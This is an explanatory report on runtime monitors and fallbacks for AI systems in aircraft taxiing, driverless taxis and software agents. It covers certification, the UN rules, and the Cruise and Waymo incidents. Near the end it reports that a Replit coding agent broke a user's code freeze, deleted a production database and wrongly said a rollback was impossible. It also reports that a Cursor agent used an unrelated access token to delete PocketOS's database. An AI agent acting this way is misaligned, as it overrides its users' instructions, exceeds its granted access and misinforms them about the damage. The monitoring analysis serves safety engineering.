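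A confidence monitor uses the network's estimate of its uncertainty, or detects patterns in the network's internal activity that have accompanied past errors. It costs little because it needs no additional sensor. But its scores, like the medical models' predicted risks, may become unreliable when conditions change. Cofer's team used its confidence monitor mainly to judge when the aircraft could resume after slowing or halting. If that monitor wrongly let the network resume, the position monitors could still stop the aircraft.

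### False alarms and the return to normal

When a monitor checks frequently, even a low false-alarm rate can cause many unnecessary stops. A ten-minute taxi with ten checks a second involves 6,000 checks. If each has one chance in 100,000 of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, about 6% of taxis will include an unnecessary stop. Stopping can be dangerous if another aircraft is about to land on the same runway, and Cofer's team included avoiding unnecessary runway stops in its safety requirements.

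The monitor could wait for three alarms in a row. This would add 0.2 s to the delay. The aircraft travels 1.6 m forward and 10 cm sideways in that time, so the required gap would grow from 2.5 m to 2.6 m. The change seems worthwhile if the errors are momentary, but it does not help much when a bad GPS signal lasts for 20 seconds.

Returning control to the network creates another problem. Suppose the monitor takes over at 2.5 m, the trusted controller steers the aircraft back to 2.6 m, and the monitor hands control back to the same unreliable network. Control may then switch back and forth between the two, a fault called chattering. Each switch may be safe by itself, but passengers would feel the brakes grabbing repeatedly, and the rapid changes could destabilise the aircraft.

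*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) addresses this with a dwell time, a period during which the trusted controller must stay in charge so that the system can settle. A less rigid version sets only an average dwell time, which allows a few quick switches if others are further apart. Designers can also require a larger gap for returning control than for taking it away, such as 4 m to return it and 2.5 m to take it away.

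Neither measure removes the cause. If the afternoon light causes the network to make errors, it will still do so after a ten-second pause. A sensible rule would be to keep the aircraft halted after the third intervention until a person has looked at it.

### Faults shared by the network and its monitor

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. The guarantee holds only if the monitor and the trusted controller run correctly in every control cycle. If they share a computer with the network, a crash of that computer stops all three. The guarantee would also fail if the brakes failed, because R assumes that they work.

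Using several monitors reduces this risk only if they fail for different reasons. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, warns that redundant parts may share software, communications, calibration or power. In the taxiing demonstration, the conventional vision monitor and the network both needed to see the centreline, so dirt or glare could affect both. The vision monitor also reset the GPS monitor's position, and the inertial monitor started from the best estimate of the other two, so a single wrong reading of the centreline could pass into all three position estimates.

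### Whether only the simple part needs certifying

This design appeals to manufacturers because they might not have to certify the network at all. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a school of thought that applies the most demanding verification to the trusted controller, the monitor and the switching logic. ASTM F3269, a standard for drones, has described such an architecture since October 2017. The standard grew out of NASA's work on avoiding collisions with the ground, and NASA slides quote the FAA's reaction as "you have found the golden ring for certifying autonomy".

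Cofer described the hope that a manufacturer could keep changing the complex software without having the whole aircraft certified again, if the FAA accepted that the monitors and architecture were sufficient. This would go further than the change control plans for medical devices, which still require the manufacturer to test each new model against agreed criteria.

The network may still need scrutiny even with a monitor in place. Suppose the network causes a dangerous drift once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor fails to stop one such drift in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, an accident will occur about once in ten million hours. That is a hundred times more often than the limit of once in a billion hours for a function whose failure could be catastrophic. To meet that limit, either the monitor must fail only once in a million drifts, or the network must cause fewer of them. The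 summary of Sha's paper states that the same rigorous standard must also apply to the complex controller.

Still, the argument is basically sound. Engineers can specify what a braking controller should do and prove that it does it, which they cannot yet do for a network that recognises painted lines. The approach saves verification work as long as the trusted part stays simple. Cofer himself doubted that it always would, and asked whether engineers could define monitors and backups that were easier to verify than the network.

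### Tasks with no simple trusted controller

Taxiing is a favourable case because the aircraft can stop, and its position and a map are enough to tell whether it is still on the pavement. Obstacles, such as a truck parked across the taxiway, would be much harder for the monitors to handle. None of Cofer's monitors checked for them, and a reliable obstacle monitor might need another neural network to recognise them.

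Bloomfield and Rushby make this objection more generally. They argue that in many systems it is difficult to build a guard that doesn't itself rely on AI to perceive its surroundings, so the trusted part has the same weakness as the part it guards. They suggest several layers of guards, each simpler than the one above, with conventional software at the bottom. They also suggest using different kinds of perception and dividing the operating domain into small pieces, so that each guard has less to recognise. These measures reduce how much the AI must be trusted, but they don't remove the need to trust it.

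Other tasks lack a simple safe action. An aircraft in flight cannot halt. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that a robot balancing or carrying a load may do more damage by stopping than by continuing. A driverless taxi has to choose where to stop before it reaches what the new UN rules call a mitigated risk condition. A software agent may already have deleted data by the time a monitor intervenes.

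Some researchers have therefore relaxed the requirement that engineers verify the backup controller in advance. In *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021), the backup can be unverified too, and the system checks during operation whether proposed commands are safe. This moves the difficulty to the checker, which needs an accurate model of how the vehicle moves and must finish its calculation in time. If it takes too long, some systems of this kind fall back on the last plan they found to be safe.

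### Flights and proposed rules since 2020

Cofer's team then worked on collision avoidance, where the fallback is a conventional program that plans a route around the other aircraft. The bibliography of *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the team's account of a flight test, published in September 2022. NASA and the helicopter maker Sikorsky have also tested collision avoidance between two helicopters. Aerospace America reports that the avoidance software worked, helped by a program that let it take control of an S-76 helicopter at the appropriate time. Ancel (2024) describes other NASA flights in which software built on run-time assurance commanded manoeuvres in response to hazards. These tests extended the idea from taxiing to flight, but a successful test flight is weak evidence about failures that should occur at most once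 in a billion hours.

The rules for certifying learned systems are unfinished. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first detailed proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to fit the general framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) opened a consultation on technical guidance that covers advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent.

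In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) asks for evidence about the neural network itself, including how developers chose its training data and how well it performs in unfamiliar conditions. It also asks how operators will detect drift, falling performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment. EASA has not adopted the view that only the simple part needs certifying, but it accepts a related argument for AI tools that aviation organisations use in their work. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool itself may not need formal approval.

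Paul and colleagues reached a similar position in an American study, which is not FAA policy. They assess the network before release, using evidence about its requirements, training data and tests. But they found that this evidence could not rule out a wrong answer to a normal image the network had not seen before, and that such an answer usually cannot be recognised from the network alone. They therefore required the flight management system, which receives the network's output, to detect the disagreement between cameras. If no human is on board to take over, the design would still need a fallback, because announcing the failure will not keep the aircraft on the runway.

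An industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also late. In August 2025, the joint committee SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114 (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a new target of December 31, 2026. The page also lists a mid-2027 target for a companion document on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

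## Driverless taxis: the rules for a safe stop and the stops that went wrong

If a driverless taxi brakes where it is and waits for help, as a taxiing aircraft usually can, it may block a fire engine or leave its passengers in a freeway lane. Its fallback therefore has to choose where to stop as well as when. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for such vehicles. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* cites an estimate that the robotaxi fleets of China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles.

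Two American companies illustrate the problems the rules must address. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has published crash rates far below those of human drivers. But its cars have also stalled across San Francisco, it has recalled its software several times, and in November 2026 it lost access to California's freeways.

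### Two treaties and one set of requirements

The forum adopted the same technical requirements twice, under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, whose members include the European Union, Japan and South Korea. Authorities there approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, and the other members accept that approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement. The United States, Canada and China belong to that agreement but not to the 1958 one. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that a global technical regulation does not bind anyone in a country until that country writes it into its own law.

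Regulation 185 is not yet in force and can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified the members on July 30 that the text will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. CTV News puts the membership at 62, so it would take 13 objections to block it. That is unlikely, because more than half of the members voted in June and all of those voted in favor. Any country can still opt out for itself. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave the wait as roughly one month, which may be right for the global technical regulation but is wrong for Regulation 185.

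Neither text governs a Waymo taxi in San Francisco. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) predicts that the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the UN text into its regulations. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which the law requires to be objective. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly acts after certification, through the investigations and recalls that the Congressional Research Service (2026) describes. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and will take comments until July 2027.

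### What a manufacturer has to show

The UN rules require a manufacturer to have a safety management system, a set of procedures and responsibilities for finding hazards, fixing them and controlling changes, from the first design until the last car leaves service. Auditors examine the system periodically. The manufacturer also writes a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk within its operating domain.

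A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. In an invented example, the claim might be that a car does not enter a freeway lane closed for roadworks. The argument would be that the car recognises cones, signs and barriers early enough to change lanes, and stops in time if it cannot. The evidence would come from thousands of simulated closures, dozens on a test track and a record of real ones. If the simulations contain only orange cones and a road crew uses flashing arrows, the simulations do not show that the car would recognise the closure, and running more of the same kind would not change that.

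The rules require tests in simulation, on a track and on public roads because each makes up for a weakness in the others. Simulation covers rare and dangerous situations but may misrepresent the sensors or the road, so manufacturers must show that their simulators are credible. Track tests take place in the physical world, but in more orderly conditions than public roads. Public roads present the full range of conditions, but a particular situation may not occur for a year. An authority may also run its own tests. According to draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website on vehicle regulation, those tests can take place inside the operating domain, at its edge or outside it.

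None of these requirements has a defined threshold for passing. The system must drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver", but the text does not specify how to measure that. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most manufacturers selling cars in America, complained to NHTSA that the comparison cannot currently be quantified. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer advocacy group, made nearly the same complaint, calling the comparison insufficient without objective criteria.

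The two groups disagree about who should review the safety case. Consumer Reports wants an independent assessment, so that manufacturers don't just vouch for themselves. The Alliance opposes approval before release in the United States, and argues that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to review safety cases in the depth the text expects. If the Alliance is right about capacity, European approvals have a weakness too, because an authority that cannot follow a safety case will end up checking only that the paperwork is complete.

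After release, the manufacturer must keep monitoring its vehicles. Each vehicle carries a data recorder for safety-related events. The company reports critical events promptly, follows up within 30 days where the rules require it, and submits safety data every year. The authorities need to be able to act on this information, so vehicles must also support remote termination, which switches off automated driving until someone restores authorisation.

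### Fallback with and without a human user

The rules distinguish automated driving systems that rely on a "fallback user", a person in the vehicle who takes over when prompted, from those that don't. Driverless taxis need the second kind. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that a system with a fallback user must check that the user is ready before it hands over control. If the user is missing or doesn't respond, the vehicle must stop itself.

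Checking that the user is ready to take over is difficult. The draft required the user to be awake and correctly seated, but the Alliance pointed out that it did not define either term clearly enough. A user could also meet both requirements while absorbed in a film. GlobalAutoRegs lists several amendments that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group proposed in October 2026. Under these amendments, the car would suspend any entertainment it was providing as soon as the handover began. It would give up control gradually as the user took over, and could take it back if the user was driving unsafely. If time ran out before the user was ready, it would abandon the handover and begin the fallback.

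A driverless taxi has no driver to hand over to, but companies often employ remote staff who answer questions from the cars, such as whether a blocked road is really closed. A British paper for the same October meeting separates this remote assistance, in which the car keeps driving, from remote driving, in which a person elsewhere takes the controls. It suggests considering new requirements for how a vehicle should perform when expected remote support doesn't arrive. The San Francisco power cut described below had tested this ten months earlier.

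### Where a vehicle may stop

The UN text calls the result of a fallback a "mitigated risk condition", the stopped state a vehicle must reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. Older documents call it a "minimal risk condition", which Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023) defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The new name is more accurate because stopping in traffic seldom reduces risk to a minimum.

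The regulation sets out when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how the vehicle gets there or where it ends up. Under the proposed explanation summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should be fully stopped with the parking brake on, and perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. It may, for example, stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder, leave the highway or drive to the nearest parking spot, depending on the situation and on what the system can still do. The guidance creates no new duties, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption.

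The four are far from equally safe. A stop in lane that only annoys people downtown can kill someone on a freeway, because the driver behind needs much more distance to stop. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², they need about 26 m to stop from 25 mph on a city street and about 104 m from 65 mph on a freeway. A bend or a lorry may also hide the stopped car until the driver is much closer than that.

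China's new national standard, GB 44721:2026, is more definite. It applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, a vehicle without a fallback user should stop in a safe area, at the roadside or within its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. A vehicle with a fallback user must be able to change lanes during the stopping manoeuvre. The standard allows a stop in the lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe to reach.

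The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposed distinguishing between "attainable" and "expected" conditions. The attainable condition is the best stop the vehicle can manage given all its limits, including those of its driving software. The expected condition is the stop it should manage given the road and the car's mechanical state, with no allowance for weak software. If a car stops in the middle lane beside an empty shoulder because its software cannot change lanes during a fallback, it meets the attainable standard but falls well short of the expected one. A manufacturer with less capable software can therefore satisfy the attainable standard more easily.

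### An unsafe stop that counts as a success

The same problem affects the reports that manufacturers send to authorities. The UN rules require them to report when a vehicle needed to reach a mitigated risk condition and failed to. In April 2026, the engineering standards body SAE proposed guidance on that duty, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). SAE pointed out that the rules do not require a report when the vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe place. The rules do not define an unsafe stopping place. They also do not require a report when the vehicle comes into conflict with other traffic on its way to a successful stop.

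Suppose a taxi loses a sensor at dusk and stops in its lane just over the crest of a hill, with its hazard lights on. Three drivers swerve around it and nobody is hurt. The fallback has succeeded, so there is no failure to report. If a fourth driver hits the taxi, the collision is reportable, but the authority has no record of the three near misses that could have warned it.

SAE's reading of the text as written seems correct. A vague duty to report "unsafe" stops would also produce uneven reports, because a cautious company would send hundreds and a relaxed one none. The rule could instead require manufacturers to log every fallback with its position, the type of road, the speed limit and the time until the car moved again, and leave the authority to decide which stops were bad. The industry has begun to develop the terms for this. SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated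 Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025) classifies the ways in which driverless vehicles stop.

Consumer Reports similarly asked NHTSA to make crash reports include whether the vehicle had begun a fallback or left its operating domain, and whether remote staff were involved. It also asked for the miles driven, so that NHTSA can calculate a crash rate. But NHTSA has been moving towards shorter reports. When it asked in 2026 to renew its reporting requirement for another three years, it said it had streamlined the form to reduce the burden and focus on safety-critical information.

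The European Commission has suggested detecting danger before a crash happens, and in October 2026 it presented work on indicators such as the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time left before a collision if nobody changes course. On an American dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, following distance separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.88, and time to collision with an AUC of 0.83. The data came from human drivers, who fail in different ways from software. A car stopped in the wrong place has no vehicle close ahead, so neither measure would flag it until someone else approached.

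### How a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light in central San Francisco. A woman was crossing against the signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked hard, hit her as well and stopped with her underneath. The Nissan's driver fled.

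The Cruise software then had to either keep the car stopped or move it out of the lane. According to the recall report Cruise later filed with NHTSA, the software classified the impact as a side collision, and it was programmed to pull over after that kind of collision. The car dragged the woman, who was trapped beneath it, about 20 feet and reached roughly 7 mph before its final stop. She survived with serious injuries.

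Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape, and most traffic laws encourage it, but it was dangerous here because the software did not have the woman's location. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, found that the system had briefly detected her legs but failed to classify or track her after the impact. The fallback therefore relied on the same perception that had just failed. It had to drive the car, whereas the taxiing aircraft's trusted controller only had to brake.

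The draft UN rules address this case almost directly. As quoted by the Alliance, they would have the vehicle "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent" after a collision. That would have prevented the dragging. The Alliance objects that in many parts of America no police officer or firefighter will arrive for some time. The delay matters because a car that stays in a fast lane after a light bump may cause another crash. British draft guidance would partly address this by letting manufacturers use remote staff to carry out a road safety agent's instructions. But someone would still have to make sure that nobody is under the car, and the Cruise case suggests that this check should not rely on the car's software alone.

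Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay still after such a collision. It estimated that without the change, a similar event could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Events that rare make the repair almost impossible to confirm by driving. If an event occurs at a constant average rate, a tester needs to drive about three times the average interval without a recurrence to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen. That would take 30 million to 300 million miles, and Cruise's driverless cars had covered about 5 million in total. The evidence for the repair therefore had to come from simulation and tests with dummies.

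### What Cruise told the regulators

The crash alone might not have ended Cruise's business. The day after the crash, Cruise staff met officials from the California Department of Motor Vehicles, NHTSA and other agencies. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that the staff had meant to play the full video without describing what it showed. Bad internet connections interfered with the playback in some meetings. Nobody from Cruise said aloud that the car had dragged the woman, although many people at the company knew by then.

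Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, though they described the impact. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, finding the vehicles unsafe and accusing Cruise of misrepresenting information about their safety. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the staff had set out to deceive the agencies in those meetings.

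The fines were small:

| Authority | Date | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 | A false report meant to influence a federal investigation |

The penalties total about $2.1 million, but losing the permits cost far more. General Motors, which had spent over $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

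A data recorder like the one the UN rules require would have helped, provided that the authority asked for the data itself and did not rely on the company's account, since Cruise already had the video. The agencies had no form with a field for what the car did after the impact. Consumer Reports now wants NHTSA to add a similar field.

### San Francisco without traffic lights

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's taxis stopped at junctions where the lights were out, and some taxis were in the way of other traffic. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

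Waymo explained the stalls in a blog post three days after the power cut. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as the law requires, but sometimes request confirmation of the scene from a remote employee before crossing. These requests are usually rare, but on December 20 the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions and sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind. Cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. The post gives the number of successful crossings but not the number of cars that got stuck, so a failure rate can't be calculated from it.

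A backlog like this can build up quickly. In an invented example, 20 employees each need 30 seconds to answer a car's question, so together they handle 40 a minute. At 10 questions a minute, hardly any car waits. If a power cut raises the rate to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour it holds 600 questions, and the next car waits 15 minutes. A test of any single car would not have revealed the problem, because an employee would have answered in 30 seconds.

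Each stalled car was arguably being careful, but harm came from many cars taking the same precaution in the same streets. A safety case written for one vehicle can easily omit this risk. The drafters of the UN rules have noticed the problem, and the amendments that the European Commission proposed in October 2026 include an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

Waymo responded by informing its cars when a district has lost power, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively and request confirmation from staff less often. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its work with first responders. The change reduces the staff's workload but also removes human checks that Waymo had considered worthwhile. The company now needs evidence that the cars handle these junctions as well without them, including when a police officer is directing traffic by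 hand in the dark.

### Waymo's recalls and what the numbers count

When Waymo recalls its cars, the owner of the fleet is recalling its own software, and usually no car has to visit a workshop. Waymo's first four recall reports to NHTSA show how the vehicle count and the number of known incidents can differ:

| Filed | Problem | Vehicles | Known incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Misjudging the path of a badly towed pickup truck | 444 | 2 collisions with the same truck |
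| June 2024 | Driving into a utility pole in an alley | 672 | 1 collision |
| May 2025 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | 16 collisions |
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | At least 19 illegal passes in Austin, Texas |

The vehicle count is the number of cars that ran the affected software. It grew mostly because the fleet grew, so the count of 3,067 in December 2025 doesn't mean that fault was seven times as bad as the first. The count can also be out of date when the report is filed. The May 2025 report covered 1,212 cars with software from before November 2024, although Waymo had already replaced that software and was operating about 1,500 cars.

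Incident counts depend on which incidents are included. NHTSA's investigation into the barrier collisions began in May 2024 with 22 reports of several kinds, including possible traffic violations. The 16 incidents in the recall report are all collisions with barriers. The figure for school buses comes from one school district with cameras on its buses, so it doesn't cover other cities, where Waymo may have done better or nobody was filming. As with the incident reports on medical devices, neither count gives a failure rate.

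The school bus violations also show why a software fix needs its own validation. Austin's school district counted 19 illegal passes between the start of the school year in August and November 20. Waymo updated its software in November and told the authorities that this addressed the problem. The district then reported more violations by updated cars and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads when children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo declined. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, replied that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but accepted that they should behave better around buses.

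If violations averaged three every two weeks, an update that did nothing would still be followed by two weeks without one about 5% of the time. Two weeks without a violation would have been fairly good evidence that the update had some effect, and a month would have been very good evidence. Few faults in driverless cars recur often enough to test a repair this quickly. Waymo's cars encountered real buses every day, and an independent party had cameras, so the company could have compared the two weeks on either side of the update before describing the problem as fixed.

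Regulators are beginning to write this principle down. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, a document on AI in vehicles prepared for the same UN working party states that a retrained system is a new version that needs fresh validation and a controlled release. Sandhu and colleagues add that the UN rules assume no car will change its own driving by learning on the road. Under these rules the fleet stays on known versions, so an investigator can at least establish which software was running when a car passed a bus.

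### Taking the fleet off the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In June 2026 it issued a recall over how its cars handled closed freeway lanes. Further recalls followed in November 2026, and California barred the company's cars from freeways.

An update to how a driverless taxi handles closed lanes must help it recognise more closures without making it detect closures that aren't there. Suppose a car drives past 1,000 real closures in a year and 100,000 places where a few cones stand harmlessly on the verge. If an update raises the share of closures it recognises from 98% to 99.9%, it avoids 19 dangerous errors. If the same update makes it brake for one harmless group of cones in 1,000, it adds 100 sudden slowdowns in fast traffic. Tests on a track full of closed lanes would show the improvement but miss these slowdowns.

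Leaving the freeway works as a safe state for the whole fleet while a repair remains unproven, and it is much less disruptive than switching the cars off. A British list of October 2026 includes remote termination among the reasons for a mitigated risk condition, so a command sent to every vehicle at once could leave hundreds of them stopped in their lanes, much as the power cut did. A freeway ban instead narrows the operating domain. Cars already on a freeway can take the next exit, and the rest plan other routes.

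Withdrawing from freeways makes trips longer, and the cars spend more of their time among pedestrians and cyclists. A five-mile detour through a town may carry more risk of a minor crash than the freeway it replaces, but less risk of a crash at 65 mph. Waymo also has to show that its cars stay off freeways, since a single mislabelled slip road on a map can put a car back on one. But the withdrawal gives Waymo a clear condition for returning, which is evidence about driving on freeways.

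### How strong is Waymo's crash record?

Waymo generally answers its critics by saying that its cars crash much less often than people do. The most detailed account is a paper by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. The paper covers 56.7 million miles that the company's cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. It compares the number of crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

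| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions | 96% |
| Injury crashes involving pedestrians | 92% |
| Injury crashes involving cyclists | 82% |
| Crashes with a serious injury or worse | 85% |

The paper is better than most company statistics because it counts crashes regardless of fault and adjusts the human figures for the streets where Waymo drives. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for those not reported to the police. That adjustment favours Waymo and rests on a national estimate, but it is too small to explain the result. If a third of injury crashes went unreported, leaving out the adjustment would shrink a 92% reduction to 88%.

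Outside evidence is consistent with the first study. The insurer Swiss Re, which has a financial interest in getting such numbers right, worked with Waymo to examine liability claims over 25.3 million miles. They found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than expected from human drivers, with two injury claims instead of 26. Claims leave out crashes for which Waymo bore no liability, so this measure is narrower than the first study's.

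Deaths are too rare for either study to show whether driverless taxis kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills no more people per mile than American drivers do. The 56.7 million miles in the Waymo paper are about a fifth of that. The reduction in serious injuries is also based on only a handful of crashes. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who often criticises the industry, has long argued that a good record on minor crashes doesn't prove a good record on fatal ones, because the two can have different causes.

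The comparison is also with an average across human drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. The UN standard is higher: a competent and careful driver. Waymo attempted that comparison in 2022 by simulating 16 situations reconstructed from fatal crashes. Its software avoided 12 of the collisions, and a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver avoided 10. The result is encouraging, but the difference is only two situations, and Waymo designed both the software and the model driver.

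Crash rates also exclude much of what went wrong in the cases described in this section, such as a car waiting at a dark junction for a quarter of an hour or driving past a school bus while no child is crossing. Kusano and colleagues averaged over many versions of the software, so a recent fault would barely change their figures. They also compared driving only on ordinary streets. Their results are good reason to let Waymo's cars carry passengers through Phoenix at 35 mph, but they include no evidence about freeways.

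## Software agents whose actions cannot be undone

In a software agent, a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools that can run commands, edit files or make payments. Stopping is a less reliable safeguard for these agents than for a driverless taxi, which usually prevents further harm by stopping in a safe place. An agent that stops partway through a task may leave a customer paying for a booking that no longer exists, and nobody can recall the emails it has already sent. In two of the best-documented failures, an agent deleted a company's production database, the live one its customers depend on.

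### The Replit deletion

Replit sells a coding agent to people who may not know how to program. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was nine days into building an app with it. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change without his permission. According to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and the agent still had direct access to the production database. Lemkin had not expected the app to use that same database for development.

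After some queries returned no results, the agent ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked. This reply is poor evidence about the cause, because a language model generates explanations of its behaviour in the same way as any other text, and they may be wrong.

Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's own quick-start guide said a rollback also reverses database changes. SaaStr attributes the error to the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation on the subject. The day after the recovery, Lemkin posted that nobody could enforce a freeze on Replit, and the agent broke the freeze again within seconds,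 according to *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), a report from The Register stored in the AI Incident Database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit now states that the agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data from a read-only copy. If a user removes a production database by mistake, Replit can restore it within seven days of the removal.

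SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Separating the databases is the stronger fix because it protects the live data even if the agent ignores every instruction.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. Its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it encountered a credential that did not match. It searched for another, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the incident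 to April 24, 2026.

Somebody had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. Crane complained that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company did offer them, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.

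Railway's dashboard also had a safeguard that would have prevented the loss, since anyone who deleted a volume there had 48 hours to undo it. But the agent had used the API, where deletion was immediate because Railway had built the API for scripts that do exactly what an engineer wrote.

The deletion also made the volume's backups unavailable, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of them. Railway keeps separate offsite backups for disasters, and by April 27 it had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to its API and to the backups.

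Neither company lost its data permanently, but these outcomes are weak evidence of how such incidents usually end. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a case in which months of work were lost.

### Why stopping is not always safe

Suppose an agent has to cancel a car booking, refund the customer and send a confirmation. If a monitor halts it after the cancellation, the customer has neither the car nor the money. If the monitor halts it after the refund but before the confirmation, the customer has the money but may still turn up for the car.

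PocketOS had a version of this problem after it restored the old backup. Its newest customers were missing from the database, but the payment service Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected that reconciling the database with Stripe's records would take weeks.

Databases partly solve this with transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the agent stops halfway, the database discards the changes made so far. But a transaction in the booking database cannot cover Stripe or the customer's inbox, because other companies run those.

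For tasks that cross such boundaries, pausing and resuming later is often safer. The workflow software records each completed step, so a restarted task can continue from the last one. According to a page from the conference organiser AI Engineer, every action with an outside effect has to sit inside a recorded step, and new code may no longer match the old record. If the software crashes after making a payment but before recording it, the restarted task may pay twice. Payment services can prevent this if each request carries a unique reference, since the service will recognise the second request as a repeat.

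### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

How much damage a halt or a mistake can do depends largely on whether somebody can reverse the actions already taken.

| Kind of action | Example | Main safeguard | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Editing a file, deleting a record that has a backup | Snapshots and rollback | The backup may be old, or deleted along with the original |
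| Compensable | Charging a card | A compensating step, such as a refund | The customer may already have suffered a loss |
| Irreversible | Emailing private data to a stranger | Approval before the act | The approver may not read the request |

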